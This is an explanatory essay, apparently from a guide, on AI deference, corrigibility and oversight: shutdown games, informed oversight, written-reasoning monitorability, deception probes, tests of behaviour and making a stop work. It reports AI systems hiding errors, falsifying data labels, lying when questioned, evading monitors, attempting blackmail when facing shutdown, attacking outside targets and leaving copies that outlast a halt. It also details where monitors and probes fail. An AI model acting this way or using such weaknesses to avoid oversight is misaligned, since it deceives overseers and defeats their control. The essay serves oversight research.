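Giving an agent less information does not reliably make it wait more either. In another example, an agent offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. The fixes always help a novice, but they help an expert only if there are many bugs. An agent that can tell few, some and many bugs apart waits when there are few or some, and acts alone when there are many. If it cannot distinguish some from many, it waits only when there are few, because fixing the bugs is worthwhile on average across the other two cases and the programmer cannot tell those cases apart.

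A limited channel for messages can have a similar effect. In a third example, the agent makes one of three observations, two of them rare. With no messages, it always waits. With two possible messages, it can use them to tell the human which rare observation it made, and act alone on the common one. If each rare observation has a 1% chance, the agent then waits only 2% of the time. Under the paper's payoffs, a plan that always waits can do equally well, but reducing each of the two smallest losses by a quarter makes acting the better choice. With a third message, the agent can report everything it sees, and always waiting is again optimal.

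Full reporting would also solve the original file game. If the agent could tell the user which code it had, it would wait every time, and the user would allow exactly the two good combinations. The average would be 2, which is better than under any plan in which the agent stays silent. This is a strong reason to narrow the gap in knowledge before deciding who should defer.

These effects do not depend on the human inferring anything from the agent's silence. Garber and colleagues also studied humans who decide from their own observations and ignore that the agent has asked. Making the human better informed or the agent less informed could still lead the agent to wait less. Giving such a human more information also sometimes lowered the payoff, so an agent could have an incentive to keep the human less informed.

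The examples prove that these effects are possible, but Garber and colleagues leave open whether they arise often in practice. A designer should still test whether a new display or sensor makes an agent ask more or less, because the theory allows either result.

### Questions that cost something

The original game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a broader framework in which a robot learns what a human wants by working with them. The game assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking the human, that the human is rational, and that the game is played only once. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that minor changes to any of these assumptions can produce an agent that does not defer.

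In the tank example, waiting for a perfect operator gains 3 over acting alone. If the penalty for taking up the operator's attention is more than 3, the robot drains the tank without asking. If the robot is 99% sure that the tank holds waste, the gain is only 0.06, so almost any penalty stops it from asking. The robot also becomes more likely to act without asking as it repeats the task, because each answer teaches it more about what the operator wants and reduces the gain from asking again.

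When asking carries a penalty, a robot may stop deferring over small possible losses but still defer over large ones. Suppose the 1% chance concerns a loss of 600 instead of 6. Waiting for a perfect operator then gains 6 on average over acting alone, so the robot would still ask if asking reduced its payoff by 5. Freedman and Gleave suggest that this nearly deferential behaviour may protect against the most catastrophic outcomes, and that it may make more sense to treat willingness to accept correction as a matter of degree. The protection depends on the robot recognising that the catastrophe is possible, since a danger to which it assigns zero probability adds nothing to the value of asking.

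The drawbacks of asking a question also depend on how the human responds. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) penalizes asking separately from overseeing, so a question still incurs a penalty when the human lets the action proceed without oversight, although it prevents nothing. In the same model, an agent that asks only in dangerous cases reveals the danger by asking, so the human can choose the right correction. If it asks in every case, even a human who never tires learns nothing from the question and has to respond to safe and dangerous cases alike.

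### The case for less deference

One response to these results is that an agent should defer less where it knows more. The best argument for this is that the human would choose it too. In the File Deletion Game, a user who understood the payoffs would tell the agent in advance to run legacy code without asking, because insisting on approving everything would give up 0.75 out of 1.75, or 43% of the benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly conclude that if a robot knows exactly what the human wants and expects the human to choose badly, it should take steps to prevent that.

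The argument is more persuasive for acting without asking than for disabling a switch. In the games, these are the same move, because either way the human cannot decide before the agent acts. In real work they are very different, because a user who lets an agent run legacy code without asking can still interrupt it halfway, withdraw the permission the next day or switch the agent off. The results therefore support conditional authority, but they give much weaker support to letting an agent block an override on the grounds that it knows better.

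Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff both players maximise may not capture everything the human prefers, in which case avoiding shutdown to maximise it could be a concern. For example, the file agent's user may care about a backup that the payoff table omits. If the agent acts alone because the table favours doing so, it would then be making a mistake that it cannot detect.

### The case for deference as a rule

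The other response, from research on corrigibility, is that deference should not depend on the agent's own estimate of its advantage. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates with any intervention that its creators see as a correction, even though a rational agent would normally have reasons to resist. Because the definition depends on how the creators see the intervention, a corrigible agent cooperates even when it thinks they are mistaken.

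Soares and colleagues looked for a goal that would make an agent shut down safely when someone presses a button. The agent should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and it should pass the same behaviour on to any subsystems it builds. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes one approach, which combines two goals and uses a switch to change the agent from one to the other. Roughly, if the agent expects a utility of 2 from carrying on, its designers credit it with 2 when the operator stops it, so it gains nothing by resisting.

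Indifference is a weak form of cooperation because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report, it at best leaves a robot with no preference between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such a robot also has no reason to repair a switch used only for shutdown. They therefore preferred a robot that seeks the human's decision as evidence, but that robot is only as reliable as its model of the human and the human's values.

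*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how deference can fail. In its scenarios, a programmer's error in the robot's reward function removes the robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands. Suppose somebody forgot to include harm to neighbours in the plant robot's list of possible losses. When the operator stops it from venting a tank, the robot finds no loss that would explain the order, so it concludes that the operator is mistaken. Carey argues for systems whose obedience to shutdown commands depends on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works.

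The best argument for deference as a rule is that an override matters most when the agent is wrong, and an agent that is wrong about the situation is often also wrong about its own advantage. In the tank example, suppose the odds of a good result are even but the robot is 99% sure of one, and the operator errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.84 and waiting 8.9, so it acts. At the true odds, acting is worth 2 and waiting 4.2.

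*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) turns the rule into a ranking of five separate goals: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact, and the task itself. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference. Nayebi claims to prove that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable game. In the File Deletion Game, putting deference first means always waiting, which loses 0.75 on average unless the agent can tell the user what it has seen.

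Others doubt that an agent can safely have a separate task goal at all. According to Robert Wiblin's interview notes, AI safety researcher Max Harms argues that such a goal creates drives that work against corrigibility, and proposes training an agent with corrigibility as its only goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a more hopeful mechanism, proposed by Paul Christiano, in which training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown makes corrigibility stable. Experiments on shutdown can test whether training has this effect in practice.

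A rule of deference makes an agent obey whoever controls the channel, including someone with a stolen key, and it doesn't correct the operator's bad decisions. It also has to cover cases where nobody answers. During a fast leak, for example, a corrigible robot can still close the valve under its standing orders, provided it accepts the operator's decision when one arrives.

### How wrong the agent can afford to be

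Much of this dispute turns on how often the agent misjudges what it sees, and how much a misjudgment costs. The File Deletion Game can illustrate both. Suppose the agent sometimes mistakes one type of code for the other without knowing it. It follows the better plan, running what it takes for legacy code and waiting with the rest. If its error rate is *r*, this plan is worth 1.75 − 2*r*, while always waiting is still worth 1. The table shows how the limit changes if running modern code on version 1.0 does more damage:

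| Loss from a crash | Error rate above which always waiting is better |
|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% |
| 50 | 5.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

If the penalty for a crash is 5, even a careless agent should act on what it sees, but if the penalty is 500, it should do so only if it is right more than 99% of the time. The agent cannot tell on its own whether it is that accurate, because by assumption it does not notice its mistakes.

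Testers, however, can measure the error rate by giving the file agent code of a known type and counting its mistakes. If the tests resemble real use, about 500 correct answers in a row would give 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.6%. The designers could then allow the agent to run legacy code unprompted. This keeps most of the benefit that the first camp wants, and it meets the second camp's objection because the permission is based on a measurement that the agent did not make. Like graduated autonomy, it does not work for rare, severe actions, where the case for deference as a rule is stronger.

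### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study the problem over many steps instead of one. They leave a trained agent unchanged and add a layer that controls when the agent consults a human. At each step, the agent proposes an action and the layer chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
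|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

In the terms used here, the human has no override, because they can change the outcome only if the agent asks, even if they are already watching. Overman and Bayati chose this design to study what would make an agent defer willingly where forced intervention is impractical.

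The main guarantee is that if an agent benefits from no longer asking the human in some situation, the change cannot make the human worse off. The same holds for a series of such changes, provided each one benefits the agent.

The guarantee depends on two conditions. The first is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, which means that when either player changes their own behaviour, a single shared quantity, the potential, changes by the same amount as that player's value. If the agent gains by playing instead of asking, the potential therefore rises by the amount of the gain. The human's value rises by that amount too, plus or minus any change in a separate term that depends on the agent's behaviour. The second condition, called the ask-burden assumption, is that this term does not fall when the agent stops asking, so the human gets no separate benefit from being consulted. This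 condition could fail if, for example, an operator learns about the plant from the robot's questions.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. The guarantee then nearly restates the assumption, because whatever benefits one benefits the other by definition. Overman and Bayati also describe a version with different rewards, in which the only correction is shutdown. They assume in this version that carrying out the proposed action is worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. This excludes actions that are good for the agent and bad for the human, which are the ones an operator would most want to stop.

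An approximate guarantee holds if each player's private reward differs from the shared one by at most κ per step. The human can then lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 40. The penalty for a safety violation in one test is 50, so a small difference in rewards at each step can permit a loss almost as large as that penalty.

They also prove that if any safe way of playing exists, there is one that needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight by changing their behaviour alone without making play unsafe. The designer has to specify which actions are unsafe in every situation. The result also does not rule out a bad equilibrium in which the agent never asks, the human always trusts, and the agent carries out unsafe actions. Neither player can fix this alone, because the agent is penalised for asking a human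 who always trusts and the asking changes nothing, while overseeing an agent that never asks is equally pointless.

In one test, the agent's usual route across a grid ran through lava added after its training. The human could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so they corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the agent and human consulted each other on 28% of steps. The human knew much less than the agent about the task, but deferring to them worked because they could see a danger the agent had never learned to avoid.

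The other test used 144 simulated tasks with tools such as email and smart locks, and the researchers kept 30 of the tasks for testing. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer stepped in at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. However, the overseer was a second language model trained on the same reward, and its intervention at a risky step always prevented the harm. Human overseers are less dependable, as the test of Claude Code's permission requests showed. Overman and Bayati leave trials with human overseers to future work.

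## Giving advisers evidence of the system's internal state

An adviser who takes over halfway through a job can see what the agent has done but not why. Suppose the plant robot opens a drain valve because a blocked pipe is filling with hot water, then hands the next decision to an adviser. The adviser sees only an open valve and a puddle. Closing the valve looks sensible but would burst the pipe. An adviser who had done the whole job alone would have known to leave it open.

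This is a problem for Kosoy's theory of delegation, which requires a sane adviser, meaning one who never takes a ruinous action. In a 2018 discussion of Kosoy's research agenda, a reader asked why anyone should assume such an adviser exists, since judging which actions are catastrophic seems to require understanding the agent's model of the world. Kosoy replied that an adviser might well act sanely alone, but that it was not reasonable to assume this when the adviser works with the agent.

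Advisers need evidence of an agent's internal state because its next action depends on that state as well as on what it has just observed. Theorists often leave the internal state out, since the full history of observations and actions determines how likely each state is. This works in a proof about information, but nobody can do the calculation in practice. If 40 yes-or-no judgements lie behind the robot's valve settings, the adviser would have to weigh about a trillion combinations, which would take 35,000 years at one a second. The adviser has this problem even if the agent does exactly what the adviser would have done, because the reasoning behind those steps is still hidden.

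As a remedy, Kosoy suggested that the adviser keep a diary, writing down as much of their reasoning as possible while they work. The diary counts as part of the environment, so an agent that learns to act like a sane adviser also learns to keep the diary, and whoever takes over can read it. The designers might also build in the rules for using the diary and an assumption that writing in it has no side effects on the world.

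The reader objected that an agent might do something the adviser has never understood, such as building a nuclear reactor. The agent could first write the reactor plan in the diary, but this seemed to the reader like transparency by another name. Kosoy accepted the comparison but said the diary has an advantage because designers would not need a separate technique to make the agent transparent. A sane adviser would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of reactors, so an agent that follows the adviser's standards would not either.

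This explains why the agent would write an explanation, but not how the adviser would know the explanation was right. The adviser's own diaries cover only work the adviser understands, so they contain no example of a good reactor plan to compare with. The assumption about side effects is also doubtful once people rely on the diary, since an entry that persuades an adviser to approve a reactor has a large effect on the world. Kosoy offered the diary as an idea that still needed formal analysis.

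### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano's work on informed oversight explains why a more capable adviser may not solve the problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong overseer who rewards a weaker agent for its work. The agent will do its best only if the overseer can tell good work from bad, and the overseer may be unable to do so because the agent considered things while working that the overseer did not.

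In one example, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands in only some of the numbers, which are useful only if they belong to a complete solution. The overseer is better at Sudoku and can find other solutions, but most of them will not match the agent's numbers, so the overseer cannot tell whether those numbers are right. In another example, the agent produces pictures of cats, which are good only if they contain no hidden message. An overseer who cannot detect such messages has to give every picture the same score.

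A comment on the page points out that the Sudoku solver can prove its numbers are right by showing the rest of the grid, but nobody can give a short proof that a picture contains no message. Revealing a message would prove that the picture does contain one. Most real decisions have arguments on both sides, so the overseer needs some way to bring out the arguments against a plan. For example, the plant robot can show that a tank's pressure is too high, but it cannot easily show that venting the tank has no other drawback.

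Letting the overseer see how the agent reached its answer would help only if the overseer can interpret what they see. Christiano adds that sharing all the agent's observations is not enough if the agent understands something in them that the overseer does not. A security analyst may have the same network logs as a defensive agent and still not see why one line matters.

### Feedback from a limited view

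An overseer with a limited view can also teach an agent to look good instead of doing well. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs and training favours the kind they prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when those people see only part of what the agent did.

The main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. The following numbers are invented. A successful installation is worth 10. When the user sees a log with no errors and no sign of success, they think there is a 90% chance that the assistant left the system alone and a 10% chance that it hid a failure.

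| What happens | True value | What the user sees | User's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant leaves the system alone | 0 | A clean log | −0.6 |
| It fails and shows the error | −5 | An error | −5 |
| It fails and hides the error | −6 | A clean log | −0.6 |

Hiding a failure makes the outcome slightly worse, because nobody repairs the damage, but raises the user's estimate of the outcome by 4.4. If 30% of attempts succeed, trying every time and hiding the failures appears to be worth about 2.6 on average. The true average is −1.2, so the assistant should have left the system alone.

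In general, training of this kind maximises the value that the human infers. If *s* is what actually happened, *O*(*s*) is what the human observed, and *B* is their belief about what could have produced it, the inferred value is

*G*ₒ(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) *G*(*s*′)

where *G* is the true value and the sum runs over every course of events *s*′ that the human considers possible. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent makes people overestimate its work more than they would under the best policy. They call it overjustification when the agent gives up some real value to correct an estimate that is too low, for example by filling a log with unnecessary detail. They prove that if each course of events always produces the same observation, a policy that is best by the inferred value but not by the true value must show at least one of the two.

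Making the user more suspicious would not solve the problem. In the example, hiding errors improves the user's estimate unless the user thinks that more than 83% of clean logs conceal a failure. With a user that suspicious, the assistant would get a bad score for sensibly leaving a system alone, and would have a reason to waste effort proving that it had done so.

A better remedy is to model what the human believed when they gave the feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an earlier experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand. Sometimes the hand was only in front of a ball, but the viewers thought it had grasped the ball and gave it a good score. If the designers know what the viewers believed, they can credit the score to grasping and train the robot to grasp the ball.

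Lang and Forré treat a belief as a list of features, each with a strength. The human's score is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the human values that feature. Knowing the beliefs and scores may not be enough to recover the values. Suppose an operator always believes that the plant robot clears gas and silences an alarm together, and gives the pair a score of 5. Clearing gas could be worth 8 and silencing the alarm −3, or they could be worth 2 and 3. An operator with the first set of values would object to a robot that silenced alarms without clearing any gas, while one with the second set would be mildly pleased. The ambiguity disappears if the operator's beliefs vary enough across observations to separate the features.

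Designers will rarely know exactly what an operator believes, so Lang and Forré also study looser models that include the true beliefs as one possibility. They suggest building these from large AI models. Their results are theoretical, and for now it is more practical to give the operator a better view of the system.

### The agent's own explanation

The simplest way to learn an agent's reasons is to ask for them. An explanation is most useful when it contains claims the adviser can check. If the plant robot explains that it opened the drain because pressure was rising in pipe 4, the adviser can look at the gauge on that pipe. An explanation that sounds reasonable but can't be checked is much weaker evidence.

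One way to test an agent's explanations is to change something that affects its answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. OpenAI ran such tests on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in one set of health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged such an influence more often than those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the reasoning Astra wrote before answering gave a justification that appeared independent of the influence, which made the influence harder to detect. Advisers should therefore compare a model's explanation with its written reasoning when both are available, because the two can differ.

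Explanations are most misleading when the truth would count against the agent. Christiano considered rewarding an agent both for the overseer's approval and for how informative its explanation is. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders objects that the two rewards conflict whenever a good explanation would lower the overseer's opinion of the action. Rewarding informativeness can also lead the agent to choose actions because they are easy to explain.

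An adviser who asks a system follow-up questions may get the same false answer again. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld corrections.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write a long working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can reveal more than an explanation because the model uses it to work out its answer or action. A model that needs several written steps to solve a problem must write at least some of them where an adviser can read them.

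Written reasoning is useful only if people can follow it and it includes the steps that matter. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) call these properties legibility and coverage, and measure both with a second language model. They checked the measure by deliberately degrading samples of reasoning, then applied it to several leading models, which scored highly. They say it measures reasoning under ordinary conditions and does not replace tests against a deliberately evasive model.

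Researchers have also tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments in which they cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after someone breaks a crucial step, the model probably did not rely on that step. The results vary by model and task, so an adviser cannot assume that a model's reasoning will be as informative in a chemical plant as it was on mathematics problems. Reasoning can also omit a key factor even when everything it includes is accurate.

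OpenAI's results for Astra show how quickly a model's written reasoning can become weaker evidence. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. In the main tests, a second model read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done, and the testers compared its answers with known facts. The second model did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

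Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short or nearly empty, and in many tests the gap narrowed when the two models wrote similar amounts. Astra can also do much more without writing anything first. According to OpenAI, tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks a model can do this way may have become about ten times longer. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to do so.

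OpenAI considers Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor, and Astra's actions gave its monitors more information than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. But OpenAI warned that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour, and called for methods that don't rely only on written reasoning.

Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside safety researchers feared other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not think it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

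A detailed record that mentions no danger gives an adviser more evidence than a nearly empty one. If the plant robot writes three pages about the tank's pressure and wind direction and mentions no danger, that is some evidence that the plan is safe. If it writes only "Venting tank", the adviser has learned almost nothing and should record the check as not done.

### Readings of internal activations

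Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text. The most common tool is a probe, a small classifier that they train on activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. A probe may detect information that does not appear in the model's written output.

A probe's summary statistics can overstate how well it works in use. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe designed to detect falsified claims in the work of AI agents. Its AUROC was 0.979, which is close to perfect separation. It caught 56.8% of the falsified cases when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold was set to flag 1%.

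The agent was a version of Google's Gemini, but the researchers fed the transcript of its work through a different model and probed that model's activations. This method could help an adviser who has no access to the agent's own network, but it cannot reveal a belief that left no trace in the transcript.

A probe that works well in one setting may fail in another. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes for detecting false denials by models with hidden goals. In what the paper calls the enterprise tier, the probes caught 94% of false denials while wrongly flagging 2% of honest ones. In the free tier, with the same rate of false alarms, they caught only 2%, which is no better than chance.

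A probe may learn to detect something other than what its designers intended. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that one type of probe detected whether a model had been working under deceptive instructions, not whether it had actually deceived anyone. Probes trained only on neutrally worded examples failed after trivial changes of style, although adding examples in four other styles improved their performance on new styles.

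Deception takes different forms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that using the single best probe for all forms improved AUROC by only 0.032, while matching probes to forms could have improved it by 0.108. An adviser should therefore decide which form to look for before choosing a probe, because detecting invented sensor readings may require a probe trained differently from one that detects concealed goals.

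Other tools produce words instead of a score. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about activations. One test uses a model that has learned a secret word and never writes it, so a correct answer must come from the activations. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training on such material can leave an oracle unable to detect the concept it should reveal, so an oracle that finds nothing may have missed something.

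*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two models, one to describe an activation in words and the other to try to reconstruct the activation from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, though some details may still be wrong.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a cheaper method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian lens, as the researchers call it, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. To build it, they measured how a small change in an activation, *h*, changes the network's final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts to get a matrix, *J*. The lens then scores every word in the model's vocabulary:

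scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Here *W* is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final layer into words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. Averaging over many texts separates the words the model is generally disposed to produce from those it happens to produce in one text. The result is a short list of words that a person can read without special training.

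Some of the readings would have been useful to an adviser. When one of Anthropic's models failed to find a bug in some code, it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The words "panic" and "fake" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything about deception. Another test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even on unrelated questions, but never for a comparison model without the hidden aim.

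These cases show that the lens can find a concealed plan, but not how many it would miss. It reads only concepts that match a single unit of the model's vocabulary, and it lists them without showing how they relate. "Valve", "leak" and "hide" could mean that the robot plans to hide a leak or that it suspects someone else of hiding one. Some readings make no sense. Well-practised behaviour can also bypass the part of the network the lens reads. The researchers recommend using the lens to select records for review, but do not consider it sufficient for monitoring on its own.

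### Tests of behaviour

Testers can watch what a system does in many situations instead of interpreting its internals. Behaviour is what ultimately matters, and a test can measure how often the system fails. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes the system will behave the same way in use as it did in testing.

OpenAI tried to make its tests realistic by replaying 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and letting Astra take the next turn, while another model simulated the results of its actions. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. To check the realism, OpenAI had a judge model pick the real record from pairs containing one real and one simulated record. The judge chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time, whereas a perfect simulation would be chosen half the time.

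However, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which was done by a mix of models. Apollo Research found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

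The Jacobian lens gave a more direct test of whether this awareness affects behaviour. The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional office where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. They then suppressed the internal directions linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in the other 167, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test only partly explained its good behaviour.

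Other research suggests that the effect is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews studies that distinguish recognising a test from acting on it, including one in which only five of 25 models changed their compliance by more than one percentage point. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which tested 37 openly available models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. An adviser should therefore ask how the system behaved in tests it showed no sign of recognising, though it may have recognised some of them without saying so.

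The wording of a test can matter even more. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Both results are valid, and an adviser needs to know which test's instructions were closer to those the agent will receive. The institute could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that the exercise was simulated had affected its actions.

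### A second system's assessment

No adviser can review everything an agent writes and does, so a second AI system often reviews it first. OpenAI runs such a monitor on all of Astra's tool use. The monitor receives the inputs, the written reasoning, the actions and their results, and flags suspicious cases for people to review.

A second system adds speed and consistency but has the same problem of informed oversight as a human. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can usually recognize highly destructive behavior from the agent's actions alone. Deliberately poor work is much harder to identify because it looks like an honest failure. The second system may also share the agent's mistakes, particularly if both use the same model, as in the overconfident reviews that Kaddour and colleagues studied.

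OpenAI's manual reviews also found more ordinary errors. In one test, the monitor saw only the reasoning and missed an approval the user had given in a later message. In another, it treated harmless reasoning as suspicious because the agent had tried a shortcut and then undone it. The reviewers found these errors because they had the full record and an independent judgement of what had happened, which an adviser will not have during an incident.

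Planted cases can test human overseers, and they are also the best way to measure how well such a monitor works. OpenAI's monitor has given its highest severity rating only to false alarms and to cases that testers created. Without those created cases, nobody would know whether the monitor could recognise that kind of danger. The plant's safety team could add unsafe test plans to the robot's own plans, then count how many unsafe ones the monitor catches and how many safe ones it flags.

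### How much a clean result should change the adviser's mind

Those two rates determine how much the adviser should learn from a check. Suppose 5% of the robot's plans are unsafe, and a check flags 80% of unsafe plans and 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 plans, 50 are unsafe and 950 are safe. The check passes 10 of the unsafe plans and 855 of the safe ones, so a plan that passes has a 10 in 865 chance of being unsafe, or about 1.2%.

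If the check flags only 20% of unsafe plans, 40 of them pass, and the risk after a clean result is 40 in 895, or about 4.5%. The adviser has learned almost nothing, although the report on the screen looks the same. In general, let *p* be the risk beforehand, *t* the share of unsafe plans that the check flags, and *f* the share of safe plans that it flags. The risk after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *t*) / [*p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

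The table applies this to the probes described earlier, as if their published rates held for the robot's plans:

| Check | Unsafe plans flagged | Safe plans flagged | Risk after a clean result | Risk after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good check | 80% | 10% | 1.2% | 30% |
| Weak check | 20% | 10% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| Falsification probe, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 2.3% | 60% |
| Falsification probe, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 4.1% | 50% |
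| Hidden-goal probe, enterprise tier | 94% | 2% | 0.3% | 71% |
| Hidden-goal probe, free tier | 2% | 2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The stricter falsification probe is useful because a flag raises the estimated risk from 5% to 50%, but a clean result is little more reassuring than one from the weak check. Advisers can easily trust the probe's clean results too much after it has exposed several bad plans.

The published rates may also overstate how well the falsification probe works. *AgentDecept* counted detections per complete piece of work but set the false-alarm rate per turn. If a plan takes 20 turns and false alarms are independent, a 2% rate per turn means 33% of safe plans trigger at least one false alarm. A flag would then raise the risk only to about 8%, and a clean result would leave it at 3.3%.

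As with duplicated systems, extra checks help most when they are independent. Clean results from two independent checks, each as good as the first, would reduce the risk to about 0.3%, but even five clean results from weak checks would leave it at 2.8%. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and an adviser who reads the same text should count for much less than two independent checks.

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the threshold for an override. A clean result from the good check would put the risk well below the fast leak's threshold of 4.4%, while a clean result from the weak check would leave it just above. For the slow leak, whose threshold is 1.1%, even a clean result from the good check would leave the risk slightly above the threshold.

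### What to do when the evidence is weak

An adviser with a 4.5% risk and no better check available can usually change the plan so that less depends on understanding it, rather than approve or reject the whole plan. Christiano illustrates the choice between approval and rejection with an AI that proposes a particle accelerator and defends the design with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve it and see what happens, or refuse and give up everything that only the AI could have designed.

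The adviser could narrow the agent's authority. If stopping the agent would cause a loss of 10 and has a 90% chance of preventing the harm, a 4.5% risk of harm is acceptable as long as the possible loss from that harm is below about 250. The robot's plan to vent a whole tank could cause a loss of 1,000. If venting a fifth of the tank could cause a loss of 200, the adviser could permit that much. The limit has to be on the valve itself, where the robot can't control it.

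The adviser can also ask the robot to take reversible steps and to predict the result of each one beforehand. Suppose the robot writes that closing valve B will lower the pressure in pipe 4 within a minute. If the pressure falls, the adviser has some evidence that the robot understands the pipes. If it doesn't, someone can reopen the valve. These predictions also give the diary entries that a person can check. As with graduated autonomy, though, correct predictions about valves are weak evidence that the robot understands other kinds of steps.

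When a plan cannot be made smaller or reversible, the adviser should decline to certify that the evidence shows it is safe. The operator may still go ahead if waiting would be worse, but will know that they are acting out of necessity. For the tank, the adviser might write: "The monitor found nothing, but it catches only one unsafe plan in five, and the robot recorded no reasoning about the wind. I can't certify this. A wind reading from the roof would change my view."

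## Making a stop work, testing it and resuming

A stop button may end very little of what an agent has started. Suppose the plant robot has ordered the vent controller to open a tank at 3 pm, asked a second robot to hold a door open, and left a program on the plant's server that adjusts a pump every minute. If the operator cuts the robot's power at 2.55 pm, the vent still opens at 3 pm, and the robot can no longer cancel the order.

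### What keeps running after a halt

Agents made only of software can leave even more behind, because they can start work on many machines at once. Four things commonly outlast a halt:

| What remains | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued instructions | A payment scheduled for midnight | Cancelling them in the system that holds them |
| Copies | A second instance of the agent on another server | Halting every instance, and whatever restarts them |
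| Other agents | An agent that accepted part of the task before the halt | A separate stop for each one |
| Credentials still in force | A login session that a surviving process can use | Revoking the keys and closing the sessions |

Copies are easy to overlook because many servers automatically restart a program that stops. This helps after a crash but also undoes a deliberate halt.

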